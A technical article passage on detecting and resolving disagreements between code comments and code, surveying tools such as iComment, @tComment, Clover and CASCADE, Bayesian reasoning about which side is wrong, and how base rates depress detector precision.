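This approach began as a way to find bugs from code alone. In *Bugs as Deviant Behavior* (2001), Engler, Chen and colleagues looked for errors in the Linux and OpenBSD operating systems without knowing the rules the code was supposed to follow, since hardly anybody had written them down. They compared the task to catching a liar. If two witnesses contradict each other, a listener knows that at least one is wrong without knowing the truth.

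A line of code implies that its programmer believed something. One function in a Linux driver reads data through a pointer, a variable that holds a memory address, which makes sense only if the pointer points to something. Three lines later, the function checks whether the same pointer is null, meaning that it points to nothing, which makes sense only if it might be. Either the pointer can never be null and the check is useless, or it can be null and the function may crash. A search for this pattern in Linux 2.4.7 found 102 errors and raised 4 false alarms.

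Other beliefs are less certain. A programmer who calls one function after another may think that the two belong together, or the order may be a coincidence. If the pair occurs in 999 of 1,000 cases, the exception is probably a bug. Engler and colleagues scored such cases with a standard statistical formula:

z = (e/n − 0.9) / √(0.9 × 0.1 / n)

Here n is the number of places where the rule could apply, and e is the number that follow it. If 19 of 20 places follow a rule, z is about 0.75. If 190 of 200 do, the share is the same but z is about 2.36, because there is more evidence for the rule.

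Tan and colleagues applied this reasoning to comments, which they describe as "relatively redundant and independent" of the code. A tool can compare comments with code because they contain some of the same information, and a mistake in one won't necessarily appear in the other because they are partly independent.

### Counting who follows the rule

Their tool, iComment, turns a comment into a rule such as "callers must hold the lock", then counts the places in the code that follow the rule (supports) and the places that break it (violations). From these it calculates two shares:

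SP = supports / (supports + violations)

VP = 1 − SP

If SP is above a threshold, for example 80%, the tool treats the comment as correct and reports each violation as a probable bug, with SP as its confidence. Otherwise, it reports the comment as bad if VP is above a second threshold, for example 75%. It also drops rules with too little support, such as those that the examined part of the program never follows.

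Suppose a function has ten callers and its comment requires them to hold a lock:

| Callers that hold the lock | SP | VP | What the tool reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 of 10 | 90% | 10% | One probable bug |
| 6 of 10 | 60% | 40% | Nothing |
| 1 of 10 | 10% | 90% | A probable bad comment |

The last row assumes one caller is enough support, since Tan and colleagues don't give a minimum. They deliberately lean towards treating the comment as wrong because programmers test code but not comments, though evidence from the callers can outweigh that preference.

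The rule works poorly when there are few cases to count. If reset_hardware() has only two callers and one lacks the lock, SP can't exceed 50% when each caller counts once, so the rule would never report the missing lock as a bug. Besides applying the thresholds, Tan and colleagues examined every report by hand and sent the inconsistencies to the developers.

Counting also fails when a comment is about the inside of a single function, because its rule applies nowhere else. One such comment, in the Linux function pci_seq_start(), pointed to a real bug. Another Linux function, bhv_base(), went through a chain of records without first acquiring the lock its comment required, but the developers replied that the comment was left over from an earlier version.

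Fixed thresholds are a problem even with plenty of data. Engler and colleagues tried one first, but a low threshold produced too many false alarms and a high one found nothing interesting. They switched to ranking the possible errors and reading down the list until too many were false.

### Combining different kinds of evidence

A programmer can also look at which side somebody changed last and what the tests expect. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows how to combine such clues:

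new odds = prior odds × P(evidence if the comment is wrong) / P(evidence if the code is wrong)

The odds compare the probability that the comment is wrong with the probability that the code is wrong. Each clue multiplies these odds by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of seeing the clue if the comment is wrong divided by the probability of seeing it if the code is wrong. If the clue is equally likely in both cases, the ratio is 1 and the odds don't change.

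Take get_price() again, whose comment promises euros while the code returns cents. All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that in earlier conflicts of this kind the comment was wrong twice as often as the code, so the prior odds are 2:1. (Measured counts from real projects could supply this figure.) The programmer then finds five clues:

| Evidence | Chance if the comment is wrong | Chance if the code is wrong | Likelihood ratio | New odds |
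|---|---|---|---|---|
| Somebody changed the code after the comment | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 3:1 |
| A test expects 12.50 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 1/6 | 1:2 |
| One caller divides the result by 100 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 2 | 1:1 |
| A second caller does too | 0.8 | 0.4 | 2 | 2:1 |
| A third caller does too | 0.8 | 0.4 | 2 | 4:1 |

After the test, the code looked more likely to be at fault, but the final odds of 4:1 mean an 80% probability that the comment is wrong.

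When a comment is older than the code below it, that is only weak evidence that the comment is outdated. Changes to code also introduce bugs, so the same history is fairly likely if the code is wrong. Callers that divide the result by a hundred are ambiguous too, since whoever wrote them may have noticed a bug and worked around it.

Always trusting the code amounts to starting with odds so high in its favor that no evidence could change the conclusion. The starting odds can favor one side without letting it win by default. The example starts at 2:1 against the comment, and the test still reverses those odds.

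The calculation assumes that exactly one side is wrong, but if the shop wanted dollars, both the comment and the code are wrong. Few teams will have good figures for the ratios, but they can still ask how likely each clue would be if the other side were at fault.

### Copied callers and shared mistakes

Multiplying the ratios is valid only if the clues are independent of each other once we know which side is wrong. If the second and third callers are copies of the first, the three together count as only one, and the odds end at 1:1 instead of 4:1.

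Engler and colleagues found this kind of copying in real code, where programmers had pasted the contradictory null check from the Linux driver into twenty places. A tool that counted each copy separately would treat one person's mistake as if twenty people had independently written the same check.

A comment and the code below it can also share a mistake if the person who wrote both misunderstood the requirement. This is a particular risk with coding agents, which often write a function, its comment and its tests in one session. *On the risk of coding before testing* (Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis, 2026) measured the effect on tests. The study had five language models solve programming tasks and kept only the incorrect solutions that failed no more than half of the reference tests. The models' own tests detected 25% of the faults when written independently of the faulty code, but only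 14% when written after it. Asking the models to reason step by step made no difference.

Adding a second model as a reviewer may not solve the problem, because it may have the same blind spots as the first. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that a reviewing model without an outside specification only checks the code against itself. If two reviewers each miss 20% of faults, only 4% get past both when their misses are independent, but 20% do when they miss the same faults.

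*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models tend to make the same mistakes. On one set of multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each, two closely related Llama models chose the same wrong option 97% of the time when both were wrong. By chance, they would have matched a third of the time. Models from the same developer agreed more on wrong answers, and so did more accurate models. These were not coding tasks, but the result gives little reason to expect better models to make more independent errors.

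How the second model works may matter more than who made it. In *Who Verifies the Builder?*, Sion and April (2026) added 46 faults to three small services and compared the building agent's tests with those of a separate verifier. A verifier that started without the builder's conversation found more of the faults than the builder's own tests did. Using a model from another provider brought no further gain. However, the programs were correct before the researchers added the faults, so the experiment provides little evidence about misunderstandings that two models share.

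Evidence from outside the models is better at exposing shared misreadings. *BeSpec* (2026), which describes a method for repairing specifications, reports ten cases in which all of a model's candidate programs reflected the same misreading of the task. In all ten, an example published with the task revealed the error.

### Clover: adding a third witness

*Clover* (Sun, Sheng and colleagues, 2023) compares three descriptions of a function: the code, its docstring (a comment describing the whole function) and its annotations (conditions written in formal logic). For a function that finds the largest number in a list, the annotations require that the list is not empty, that the result is in the list and that no element is larger than the result.

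Clover makes six checks, one in each direction between every pair of code, annotations and docstring. In one, a program called Dafny tries to prove mathematically that the code satisfies the annotations. In each of the other five, the language model GPT-4 reconstructs one of the three from another, and Clover compares the reconstruction with the original. For example, GPT-4 writes new code from the docstring alone, and Clover runs both versions on the same five inputs.

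The reconstructions are meant to catch faults that the proof misses. Suppose the annotations required only that no element be larger than the result. The correct code would pass the proof, but so would a function that returned the largest number plus one. A model that writes code from these annotations alone may produce a different function, which would show that the annotations are too weak.

The group tested Clover on 60 textbook-level programs and four altered versions of each. Dafny alone would have accepted every altered version, but Clover rejected all 240. It accepted 45 of the 60 correct programs with one attempt at each check, and 52 with ten attempts.

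Clover also examined 33 programs from an existing dataset and rejected nine, six of which were faulty. One of the faulty programs checks whether a list is sorted. Its docstring allows an empty list, but its annotations forbid one. Clover can detect this contradiction, but someone has to decide whether the function should accept empty lists.

Passing all six checks is weaker evidence than six independent successes would be. If the checks were independent, 59% of the correct programs would pass them all in one attempt, based on the separate pass rates. In fact 75% did, because easy programs tended to pass everything. If the code, docstring and annotations all omit the same unusual case, comparing them can't reveal the omission. Sun and colleagues had not seen this happen, but they excluded versions with all three parts altered from their test. They also required docstrings precise enough to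 determine a single result for every input, and few ordinary comments are that precise.

Later work used programs containing mistakes that programmers had made themselves. In *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave three models 903 faulty solutions to programming-contest problems, along with the written requirements, and asked for formal specifications. They did not tell the models that the programs were faulty. Each model produced a specification that both matched the requirement and exposed the fault for only about a quarter of the programs. The true share may be higher, because the automatic method could not classify many of the more complex specifications.

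Sometimes the code influenced the specification meant to check it, so the specification described the faulty behavior and the program passed the proof. GPT-5.5 wrote such specifications for 27 programs. For 6 others, its specification was too weak to rule out the fault.

Hiding the code from the model would prevent this, but the model needs details of the code to write a specification that a tool can prove. For correct programs, 22.7% of the specifications that models wrote from the code alone passed the proof, compared with 9.3% of those they wrote from the requirement and the function's heading.

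A smaller step is to write the specifications in different formal languages. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) compared pairs of wrong specifications that models had written for the same task. On one benchmark, 25.2% of the pairs contained the same mistake when both specifications were in the same language, compared with 21.9% when they were in different languages. On another, the share fell from 10.1% to 5.7%. The mistakes were somewhat more independent across languages, but many still coincided.

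### When to ask

Someone who knows what the program is for can often settle the question with one reply, as the developers did for bhv_base(). But replies take time. When Tan and colleagues published their paper, developers had confirmed 19 of the 60 inconsistencies and had yet to reply about the other 41.

Whether to wait depends on what a mistake would cost. Asking is worthwhile if it costs less than the expected loss from the best guess:

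cost of asking < probability that the guess is wrong × cost of being wrong

In the get_price() example, the comment is probably wrong, but there is a 20% chance that the code is. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an online shop would lose €50,000 by charging wrong prices. The expected loss from correcting only the comment is €10,000, so the programmer should first spend an hour finding the person responsible. If the function only fills a screen that two colleagues use, and a mistake would cost €50, the same evidence gives an expected loss of €10, and the programmer may as well correct the comment without asking.

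A mistake does much less harm if somebody can undo it. A team can reverse an edit to a file in seconds, but it can't easily recover corrupted data or remove a behavior that other programs rely on. Somebody has to notice the mistake before undoing it, however, and nothing fails when a programmer deletes a correct comment.

Coding agents can also ask. Sion and April propose that an agent record an ambiguity in the specification as an open question for a person, instead of silently choosing an answer. Their example is whether an administrator may read every user's documents. An agent that finds a comment that contradicts the code could likewise leave both unchanged, finish the work that doesn't depend on the answer, and put the question in its pull request.

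If the work can't wait, the programmer or agent can risk the less harmful mistake. An unnecessary lock usually just slows a program down, although it can freeze the program if the caller already holds that lock. A missing lock can corrupt data without anyone noticing for months.

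## Which side is wrong when comment and code disagree

The get_price() example started from invented odds of 2:1 that the comment was wrong. A few studies have counted real cases, and the odds in their samples depend heavily on what the comment is about.

### Comments about locks and comments about calls

Tan and colleagues tried to decide which side was at fault in each of the 60 inconsistencies that iComment found. Each involved a comment that either stated which lock a caller must or must not hold or restricted where other code may call a function. For example, one Linux comment forbids calling free_irq() from interrupt context, when the processor has paused its work to respond to a device.

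| Topic of the comment | Bugs (confirmed by developers) | Bad comments (confirmed by developers) |
|---|---|---|
| Locks | 31 (11) | 12 (4) |
| Calls | 2 (1) | 15 (3) |
| Both | 33 (12) | 27 (7) |

A programmer who always trusted the comment would have been right in 33 of the 60 cases, and one who always trusted the code in 27. Neither does much better than tossing a coin. Trusting the comment when it was about locks and the code when the comment was about calls would have been right in 46 cases, or 77%. That figure is inflated because the rule was drawn from the same cases used to test it. Still, the topic of a comment was a much better guide here than a general preference for comments or code.

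These counts can replace the invented starting odds. The odds that the comment is wrong are 12:31 for locks and 15:2 for calls. Together, the five clues in the get_price() example doubled the odds. Clues of the same strength would raise the chance that the comment is wrong to 44% for locks and 94% for calls.

One plausible reason for the difference is that tests often fail to reveal a missing lock, while a comment listing a function's permitted callers goes out of date as soon as somebody adds a legitimate caller in another file.

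Which side is wrong varies even among comments about locking. When the Linux developers were told that ata_dev_select() was called without a lock, they replied that "there is a race there", meaning that two tasks could interfere with each other, so the code was wrong. The comment above another Linux function, new_tape_buffer(), says that its caller must not hold a certain lock, but one caller held it. In that case, the developers said the comment was wrong.

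Most labels in the table rest on the judgment of Tan and colleagues, who applied the thresholds described earlier and then read the code. They write that they are "not 100% sure" about any case except the 19 that developers confirmed. The thresholds would also misclassify a mistake shared by most callers as a bad comment. If only the confirmed cases are treated as certain, between 11 and 39 of the 43 lock cases could be bugs, as could between 1 and 14 of the 17 call cases. The contrast between the topics is therefore likely but not established.

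The sample is also narrow. Of the 60 cases, 51 came from Linux, and none was a comment like "Returns the price in euros", which describes a result rather than setting a rule for callers.

### What developers chose to change

*@tComment* (Tan, Marinov and colleagues, 2012) examines a different kind of comment, which Java programmers often write above a method to describe what happens if a caller passes null instead of a real value. The method may accept null or throw an exception, an error that stops the program unless the caller handles it. The group's tool called methods with null and compared the results with the comments.

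A study of seven open-source Java projects found 29 methods that did not match their comments. In 22 of them, the comment called for an exception but the method threw none. Three threw a different exception from the one in the comment, and four threw an exception although the comment allowed null. The researchers reported 16 of the 29 to the developers, who had confirmed and fixed five by the time the paper came out. The developers corrected the code in one case and the comment in four.

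One of these repairs was in JodaTime, a library for dates and times. The comment on the method setPeriod() required one argument to be "not null", but the method ran normally with null. The developers changed the comment on this method and on a second version of it. In Apache Commons Collections, the comment on synchronizedMap() named one type of exception, but the code threw another. The developers removed the comment.

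Five cases are too few for a reliable percentage, and the fix developers chose doesn't reliably show which side was wrong. The JodaTime developers could have made setPeriod() reject null, as the comment required, but that would have broken any program that already passed null, whereas changing a comment breaks no programs. Developers of a popular library may therefore correct the comment even when the code was the original mistake, so the count of four to one may overstate how often comments start out wrong.

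A comment like "not null" can also be read as an instruction to callers only, which leaves the method free to do anything with a null. On that reading, a method that quietly accepts null does not contradict its comment, and neither is wrong. The group chose the stricter reading because library methods need not assume that callers pass valid arguments. The JodaTime developers edited the comments, which suggests that they found the wording misleading.

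In *CASCADE*, Kiecker, Sparka and colleagues (2026) describe another case in which developers changed the comment. The method startsWithAny() in the library Apache Commons Lang checks whether a text begins with any of several strings. Its documentation described the comparison as "case insensitive", so "hell" should have matched the start of "HELLO World!", but the code treated capital and small letters as different. The developers corrected that one word, which had probably come from a neighbouring method that does ignore case. If so, the comment was wrong from the start, and checking whether somebody had changed the code after the comment was written would not have revealed the error.

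Their tool found 13 previously unknown inconsistencies in other projects, and developers have since fixed 10. To test the tool, the group collected 71 inconsistent pairs of code and documentation from past repairs. The documentation was wrong in all 71 because the group searched for commits in which developers had corrected documentation. Collections like this one can test detectors, but they can't show how often the comment is at fault.

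### Disagreements that nobody has settled

*DocPrism* (2025), the largest count of disagreements, does not identify whether the comment or the code is wrong. It covers 1,991 functions with developer-written documentation in Python, TypeScript, C++ and Java. A language model flagged possible contradictions, and the researchers checked each one by hand. They confirmed contradictions in 211 functions, or 11%. The real share is probably higher, since they checked only what the model had flagged.

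The 211 functions contained 352 contradictions. In 47% of these, the code did something that conflicted with the description. In one example, the documentation says a function returns the highest order number plus one, but the code returns the highest order number. The programmer may have forgotten to add one, or the function may never have needed to. Another 30% were features that the documentation described but the code lacked. If such a feature is unfinished, the code needs changing, but if it was abandoned, the documentation does. The remaining contradictions were mostly about names, types and parameters.

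### Failed tests and a program that is right by definition

A failed test raises the same question, except that the test may also be wrong. In *TestSuiteBench*, Egashira, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) had to answer this question for many failures. They had a coding agent write a detailed specification of each of 165 open-source programs, based on tests that the program passed. Other agents then wrote new tests from each specification without seeing the program, and some of these tests failed on the original program.

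An agent sorted the failures by whether the test was based on a misreading of the specification, the specification was incomplete or unclear, or the specification contradicted the program. To attribute a failure to a contradiction, the agent had to quote the incorrect sentence word for word and report what the program did instead. The group corrected the specification and repeated the process until gaps and contradictions in it together caused fewer than 5% of the failed tests.

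The 5% is a target the group worked towards, so it does not indicate how often ordinary specifications are wrong. The group also treated the original program as correct by definition, so they changed the specification whenever the two disagreed. They acknowledge that the specifications therefore inherit the program's bugs. In 20 cases, the specification included the exact source code position shown in an error message, which no other implementation could match. The group removed these by hand but says subtler cases may remain.

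Documentation written by developers did worse than the detailed specifications, largely because it left things out. When an agent was given the manual instead of the specification for 30 programs with extensive manuals, the share of tests that passed on the original program fell from 86.7% to 75.4%, and missing or ambiguous information caused three times as many failures per test.

The study's main result is that a program can pass every test an agent derives from the specification and still break many of the specification's requirements. The group made an average of 74 altered copies of each program, each breaking one requirement, and counted how many the agents' tests caught. The best agent, running Claude Opus 5, caught 55.5%, although 96.1% of its tests were valid. Combining its tests with those of two other models still left 41% of the altered copies undetected. For example, one of the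 programs, ast-grep, has a search command that accepts several files, and one altered copy ignored the second file. One model's test caught the fault by supplying two files, but another model's test supplied only one and missed it.

### Whether unmatched changes predict bugs

In 2007, a PostgreSQL developer who was adding comments to the code remarked that "Wrong comments are worse than none at all". Ibrahim, Bettenburg and colleagues (2011) quote this as typical programmers' folklore in *On the Relationship between Comment Update Practices and Software Bugs*, then test whether careless comment updating is associated with more bugs.

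They studied the histories of FreeBSD, PostgreSQL and Eclipse. They called a change consistent if a developer edited both a function and at least one of its comments, and inconsistent if the developer edited only one of the two. For each part of a system, they used the numbers of both kinds of change to predict the number of bugs in the following year or release. Their model for FreeBSD in 2002 was:

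log(bugs + 1) = 0.06 − 0.04 C + 0.16 I + 0.14 C × I

C is the natural logarithm of one plus the number of consistent changes, and I is the same measure for inconsistent changes. The last term makes the effect of one kind of change depend on the other. In a part of FreeBSD with no consistent changes, C is 0 and the coefficient of I is 0.16. With 19 consistent changes, C is about 3 and the coefficient rises to 0.58. Inconsistent changes therefore predicted a steeper rise in bugs where developers had also made many consistent ones.

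Counting only statistically significant improvements, models of this form had 26.8% lower prediction error on average than a model that used only the total number of changes. Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that inconsistent changes do not necessarily bring more bugs. They think the risk comes from breaking a habit, either by leaving a comment alone where developers usually update it or by editing one where they usually don't. Habits differed between the projects, as FreeBSD had about twice as many inconsistent changes as consistent ones, while Eclipse had about three times as many consistent changes as inconsistent ones.

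The group calls this reading preliminary. The last term may partly reflect activity rather than broken habits, because a part of the system with many changes of both kinds is busy, and busy code tends to have more bugs. The study also didn't check whether any comment was false. Its definition counts a change as inconsistent even when a programmer speeds up a function and rightly leaves the comment alone.

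### Whether false comments predict bugs

Radmanesh and colleagues came closer to the question by checking whether each comment matched its code. Their main figure, around 1.5, needs some explanation.

The researchers studied eight Apache projects. They found commits that had introduced bugs by tracing the faulty code back from later commits that fixed it. They took a random sample of these and an equal number of other commits, then compared each one with every commit from the previous seven days. Each commented method that differed between the two commits became one record. GPT-3.5 then judged whether the comment in the later commit matched the code there.

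| Comment and code in the later commit | Records from bug-introducing commits | Records from other commits |
|---|---|---|
| Inconsistent | 5,067 | 3,313 |
| Consistent | 34,183 | 33,962 |

The odds ratio compares the two rows:

(5,067 / 3,313) / (34,183 / 33,962) = 1.52

An odds ratio of 1 would mean no association. In this sample, 60.5% of the inconsistent records came from bug-introducing commits, compared with 50.2% of the consistent ones. The first share is only about a fifth higher than the second, although the odds ratio is 1.52, because an odds ratio compares odds rather than frequencies. These shares don't describe the projects as a whole, because the researchers sampled equal numbers of bug-introducing and other commits.

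The result is less stable than the headline figure suggests. Another table in the paper gives different totals for the same seven days, which give a ratio of 1.42. Ratios for individual projects range from 0.72, where inconsistent comments went with fewer bugs, to 2.68. When Radmanesh and colleagues extended the period to 14 days, the overall ratio fell to 1.14 and three of the eight projects were below 1. They conclude that an inconsistency is most dangerous soon after it appears, but in two projects the ratio was higher for the earlier week than for the most recent one.

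The 76,525 records also contain much less information than the same number of independent records would. A commit that changes 200 methods can supply hundreds of records, and either all of them count as bug-introducing or none do. A few large commits could therefore change the ratio for a whole project, and a margin of error calculated as if the records were independent would be too narrow.

The study is observational, so bugs may cause the mismatches rather than result from them. Suppose a method returns euros, as its comment states, and a programmer accidentally makes it return cents. The study would class the comment as outdated because it no longer fits the code, and the commit would count as evidence linking outdated comments to bugs. But the comment is still right about what the method should return, and the mismatch is the bug itself. The study didn't separate such cases from those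 in which a false comment misled somebody.

### Documentation and later fixes in AI-written code

De Michele and Tantithamthavorn also checked whether code needed more fixes after AI agents changed it without updating any documentation file. At first it seemed to need fewer. Pull requests without documentation averaged 2.11 later fixes to the same files within 30 days, compared with 3.78 for those that included it.

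But the pull requests with documentation were 3.9 times larger, and a change to 25 files gives later fixes more to land on than a change to six. When the researchers looked at one code file at a time, the difference changed direction:

| Period after the change | Files changed with documentation that later had a fix | Files changed without documentation that later had a fix |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 14.1% | 15.3% |
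| 60 days | 14.8% | 16.5% |
| 90 days | 14.9% | 16.6% |

Files changed without documentation were 8.6% to 11.7% more likely to have a later fix, an absolute difference of only 1.2 to 1.7 percentage points. The gap was larger for very small edits. Among files with one to five changed lines, 15.6% of those without documentation later had a fix, compared with 11.9% of those with it.

A pull request counted as documented even if its only documentation was an unrelated entry in a list of recent changes. The comparison also didn't account for task type. Agents documented bug fixes less often than new features, and a file that has just needed one fix may be more likely to need another.

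## How well tools can find the disagreements

Linux has about a million lines of comments, too many to check by hand, so many of the studies described so far used a tool to find comments that might contradict the code. These tools have improved a great deal since 2007, but even one that scores above 90% in a published test may raise mostly false alarms on a real project.

Precision is the share of a tool's alarms that are correct, and recall is the share of real inconsistencies it finds. A tool that flags every comment has perfect recall and very low precision. Many papers combine the two in an F1 score, their harmonic mean, which is high only when both are high.

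### Turning comments into rules

iComment, the 2007 tool, works on one topic at a time, such as locks. It has five steps:

1. It splits comments into sentences, labels each word as a noun, verb and so on, and finds the subject and object of each verb.
2. It keeps sentences that contain "lock" and at least one of the ten words most closely associated with it, such as "hold" or "acquire".
3. A decision tree, which is a series of questions learned from examples, matches the sentence to one of twelve rule templates or rejects it. One question is whether the comment is inside or outside a function. Another is whether it contains a condition.
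4. It fills in the names. For the comment above reset_hardware(), the template "R must be claimed before entering F" becomes "the instance lock must be claimed before entering reset_hardware()".
5. It checks the rule by static analysis, which means examining the code without running it. The checker follows possible paths through the program and looks for any that reach the function without the lock.

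Searching for keywords would not be enough to find comments that state rules. Tan and colleagues give the example "returns -EBUSY if a lock is held", which contains the right words but only describes a return value. To train the decision trees, they labelled an average of 18% of the relevant comments in each program by hand. The trees then classified at least 90.8% of the test comments correctly. Trees trained on one program and used on another classified 78.6% to 89.3% correctly.

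iComment raised 98 alarms from its 1,832 rules, and 38 were false, for a precision of 61%. Some false alarms came from misread comments, and others arose because the checker could not always tell when two pointers led to the same memory. The recall is unknown because measuring it would require finding every inconsistency in four large programs by other means.

iComment ignores comments that only describe code. Tan and colleagues thought these were usually consistent because they sit next to the code they describe. That now looks too optimistic, given that *DocPrism* found contradictions in at least 11% of documented functions, many of them in plain descriptions.

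### Running the code to test a comment

@tComment, the 2012 tool for comments about null, checks them by running the code. It first applies very simple rules to the comment. If a word such as "not" or "never" appears within three words of "null", it predicts that the method will throw an exception when it receives null. Otherwise, it predicts that the method will run normally. It then calls methods in random sequences, passes null to them and compares the results with its predictions.

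This is how Tan and colleagues found that JodaTime's setPeriod() runs normally with null. They built @tComment on a random tester that only reports tests that cause an error, so on its own that tester would have discarded the test that revealed this.

The reading rules would fail on a phrase like "not a problem to be null", but programmers write about null in a few standard ways. Of the 2,479 expectations, 97% to 100% were correct. Even so, *DocPrism* gives the tool's precision as only 48%. At 97% accuracy, about 74 expectations would be wrong, and only 29 methods were truly inconsistent. When real inconsistencies are this rare, a small error rate can produce as many false alarms as correct warnings.

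CASCADE, from 2026, extends the approach to any behavior the documentation describes. A language model reads a method's documentation without its code, lists what the method should do, and writes a test for each item. For startsWithAny(), which was wrongly documented as ignoring case, one test might check that "HELLO world!" counts as starting with "hello". The existing code would fail that test.

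The model may have misread the documentation, so CASCADE also has it write a new version of the method from the same text. The tool reports an inconsistency only if the new version passes a test that the existing code failed, and no test gives the opposite result. Kiecker and colleagues accept that this misses some real cases, because they think false alarms drive developers away. The check also fails if the model misreads the documentation the same way both times, because the wrong code will then pass the wrong test.

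Running the code helps when a method's behavior depends on code elsewhere. For example, startsWithAny() is case-sensitive because of a comparison several calls deeper, in another method. When Kiecker and colleagues showed GPT-4.1 mini startsWithAny() and asked whether it contained an inconsistency, the model usually answered no.

### Comparing the comment with an edit

Just-in-time detection runs while a programmer is changing the code, so it can also use the old version, whereas post-hoc detection checks a finished program. Panthaplackel, Li and colleagues (2020) trained neural networks for both in *Deep Just-In-Time Inconsistency Detection Between Comments and Source Code*.

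In one of the paper's examples, a programmer changed a method called nodeIds() to return a set instead of an array, but its comment still described an array. The just-in-time network receives the comment and the edit, with each part of the code marked as kept, inserted, deleted or replaced. It learns which words in the comment relate to which parts of the edit, then estimates whether the comment is still true.

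The networks were much more accurate when they could see the edit. On 300 hand-checked examples, half of them inconsistent, the best post-hoc network, which doesn't see the edit, was right 62.2% of the time, and the best just-in-time network, which does, was right 83.8% of the time. Adding some hand-designed clues raised this to 87.8%. A rule with no learning, which flags a comment if it shares a word with the deleted code, reached 75.7%, higher than any post-hoc network.

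Later detectors improved on these results. Nguyen, Bui and Nguyen (2025), in *Larger Is Not Always Better*, separate the removed code from the added code before giving both to a small language model. A comment that fits the removed code but not the added code is probably out of date. This separation accounts for most of their improvement.

The table gives F1 scores on Panthaplackel and colleagues' data and on CCIBench, a cleaned version of the same data by Zhong and colleagues:

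| Detector | Original data | CCIBench |
|---|---|---|
| Panthaplackel and colleagues, with added clues | 81.96% | 87.15% |
| GPT-4o, shown four similar examples | 77.24% | 82.81% |
| Zhong and colleagues (CCISolver) | 86.19% | 89.54% |
| Nguyen and colleagues | 90.89% | 93.38% |

Nguyen and colleagues' model has about 110 million parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network. It also beat three models with about 7 billion parameters each that the group had trained on the same data. The best of those three reached 88.51% on CCIBench.

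The scores on CCIBench are higher partly because its labels are cleaner. Zhong and colleagues removed trivial edits, then had three language models vote on whether each remaining "inconsistent" pair was a real contradiction, and kept those with at least two yes votes. The voting may also have removed difficult cases on which the models disagreed.

### Asking a language model directly

The simplest detector is a language model that is given a comment and its code and asked whether they agree. Early results were poor. In *DocChecker*, Dau, Guo and Bui (2023) found that GPT-3.5 was right 64.6% of the time on a test where guessing would score about 50%. Their smaller model, trained for the task, reached 72.3%.

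In a just-in-time test, GPT-3.5 without examples found 45.8% of the inconsistencies, with a precision of 68.56%. After Radmanesh and colleagues trained it on only 50 examples, it found 82.95%, with a precision of 94.4%.

Newer models without such training have the opposite problem on real projects and flag too many functions. In *DocPrism*'s test of 1,991 functions, GPT-4.1 flagged 82% to 91% of them, depending on the programming language. Much of this came from the model treating omissions as inconsistencies, even though the prompt had told it not to report them.

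*DocPrism* has the model sort the differences between documentation and code by filling in a form. The model summarises both, then answers separate questions about whether the code lacks something the documentation describes, whether the two conflict, and whether the code does anything undocumented. An ordinary program then deletes the answers to the last question. With Llama 3.1, this reduced the share of flagged functions from over 90% to 17%, and 63% of those flags were right.

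About a third of the remaining false reports occurred because the model did not have the code of a function that the method called. In other cases, the model misread an instruction to callers as a description of what the function itself does. A comment like "Caller must hold instance lock!" can lead to such a false report because the function below it should not take the lock itself.

An agent can look up the missing code. *READU* (2026) describes one that starts from the latest change to a project, searches the documentation for related terms and opens only the relevant files. In one example, a change to a Linux header file contradicted lines in the kernel's documentation, and the agent's alert listed both passages. The language models in the other tests date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may make fewer mistakes.

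### Why a good detector can raise mostly false alarms

Most edits leave the comment true. In the collection of 385,258 code changes that Radmanesh and colleagues used, only 7,359 (1.9%) were labeled as making the old comment inconsistent. Many test sets don't reflect this imbalance. Panthaplackel and colleagues discarded consistent examples until the two kinds were equal in number. The 94.4% precision of the trained GPT-3.5 was also measured on a balanced set, with 500 pairs of each kind.

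On that set, the model found about 415 of the 500 inconsistent pairs. A precision of 94.4% means that it also flagged about 25 of the 500 consistent pairs, a false-alarm rate of 4.9%. At the same rates, the full collection would produce:

- correct alarms: 82.95% of 7,359, or about 6,100
- false alarms: 4.92% of 377,899, or about 18,600

Only about a quarter of the alarms would be right. The detector would be exactly as good as before, but it would have far more consistent pairs to make mistakes on. In general,

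precision = pR / (pR + (1 − p)F)

where p is the share of pairs that are inconsistent, R is the recall and F is the false-alarm rate. The same calculation works for the other detectors, using their results on balanced sets:

| Detector | Precision, balanced set | Implied false-alarm rate | Precision if 1.9% are inconsistent | Precision if 11% are inconsistent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, trained on 50 examples | 94.4% | 4.9% | 25% | 68% |
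| Nguyen and colleagues | 94.0% | 5.9% | 23% | 66% |
| Zhong and colleagues | 89.8% | 10.1% | 15% | 52% |
| GPT-4o, shown four similar examples | 84.8% | 14.6% | 10% | 41% |

The last column uses *DocPrism*'s minimum estimate for functions in finished projects. A single edit rarely makes a comment false, but false comments accumulate, so a tool that checks a whole project has more to find than one that checks each edit. However, the detectors in the table all rely on information from an edit and would probably do worse without it.

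Radmanesh and colleagues report a precision of 90.97% and a higher recall of 96.38% on the full collection. Those figures would mean the model raised only about 700 false alarms among the 377,899 consistent pairs, a rate of 0.19%. Its false-alarm rate on the balanced set was about 26 times higher.

Even if the consistent pairs in the balanced set were unusually difficult, that probably doesn't explain the whole gap. Precision fell from 97.0% on the balanced set to 60.6% on the full set for the network by Panthaplackel and colleagues, and from 90.2% to 19.5% for Fraco, an older tool that uses fixed rules. Their false-alarm rates also improved on the full set, but only by factors of about 3.5 and 2 respectively, and both tools found a smaller share of the inconsistencies there. The paper reports the GPT-3.5 figures for the full set, though they would be unremarkable for a sample with equal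 numbers of consistent and inconsistent pairs.

A team choosing a detector therefore needs results from a test set with a realistic share of inconsistent pairs. A balanced set can show which of two detectors is better at telling consistent pairs from inconsistent ones, but it is too small to measure a very low false-alarm rate. At a rate of 0.19%, a detector would raise about one false alarm in 500 consistent pairs, and it could easily raise none or three by chance.

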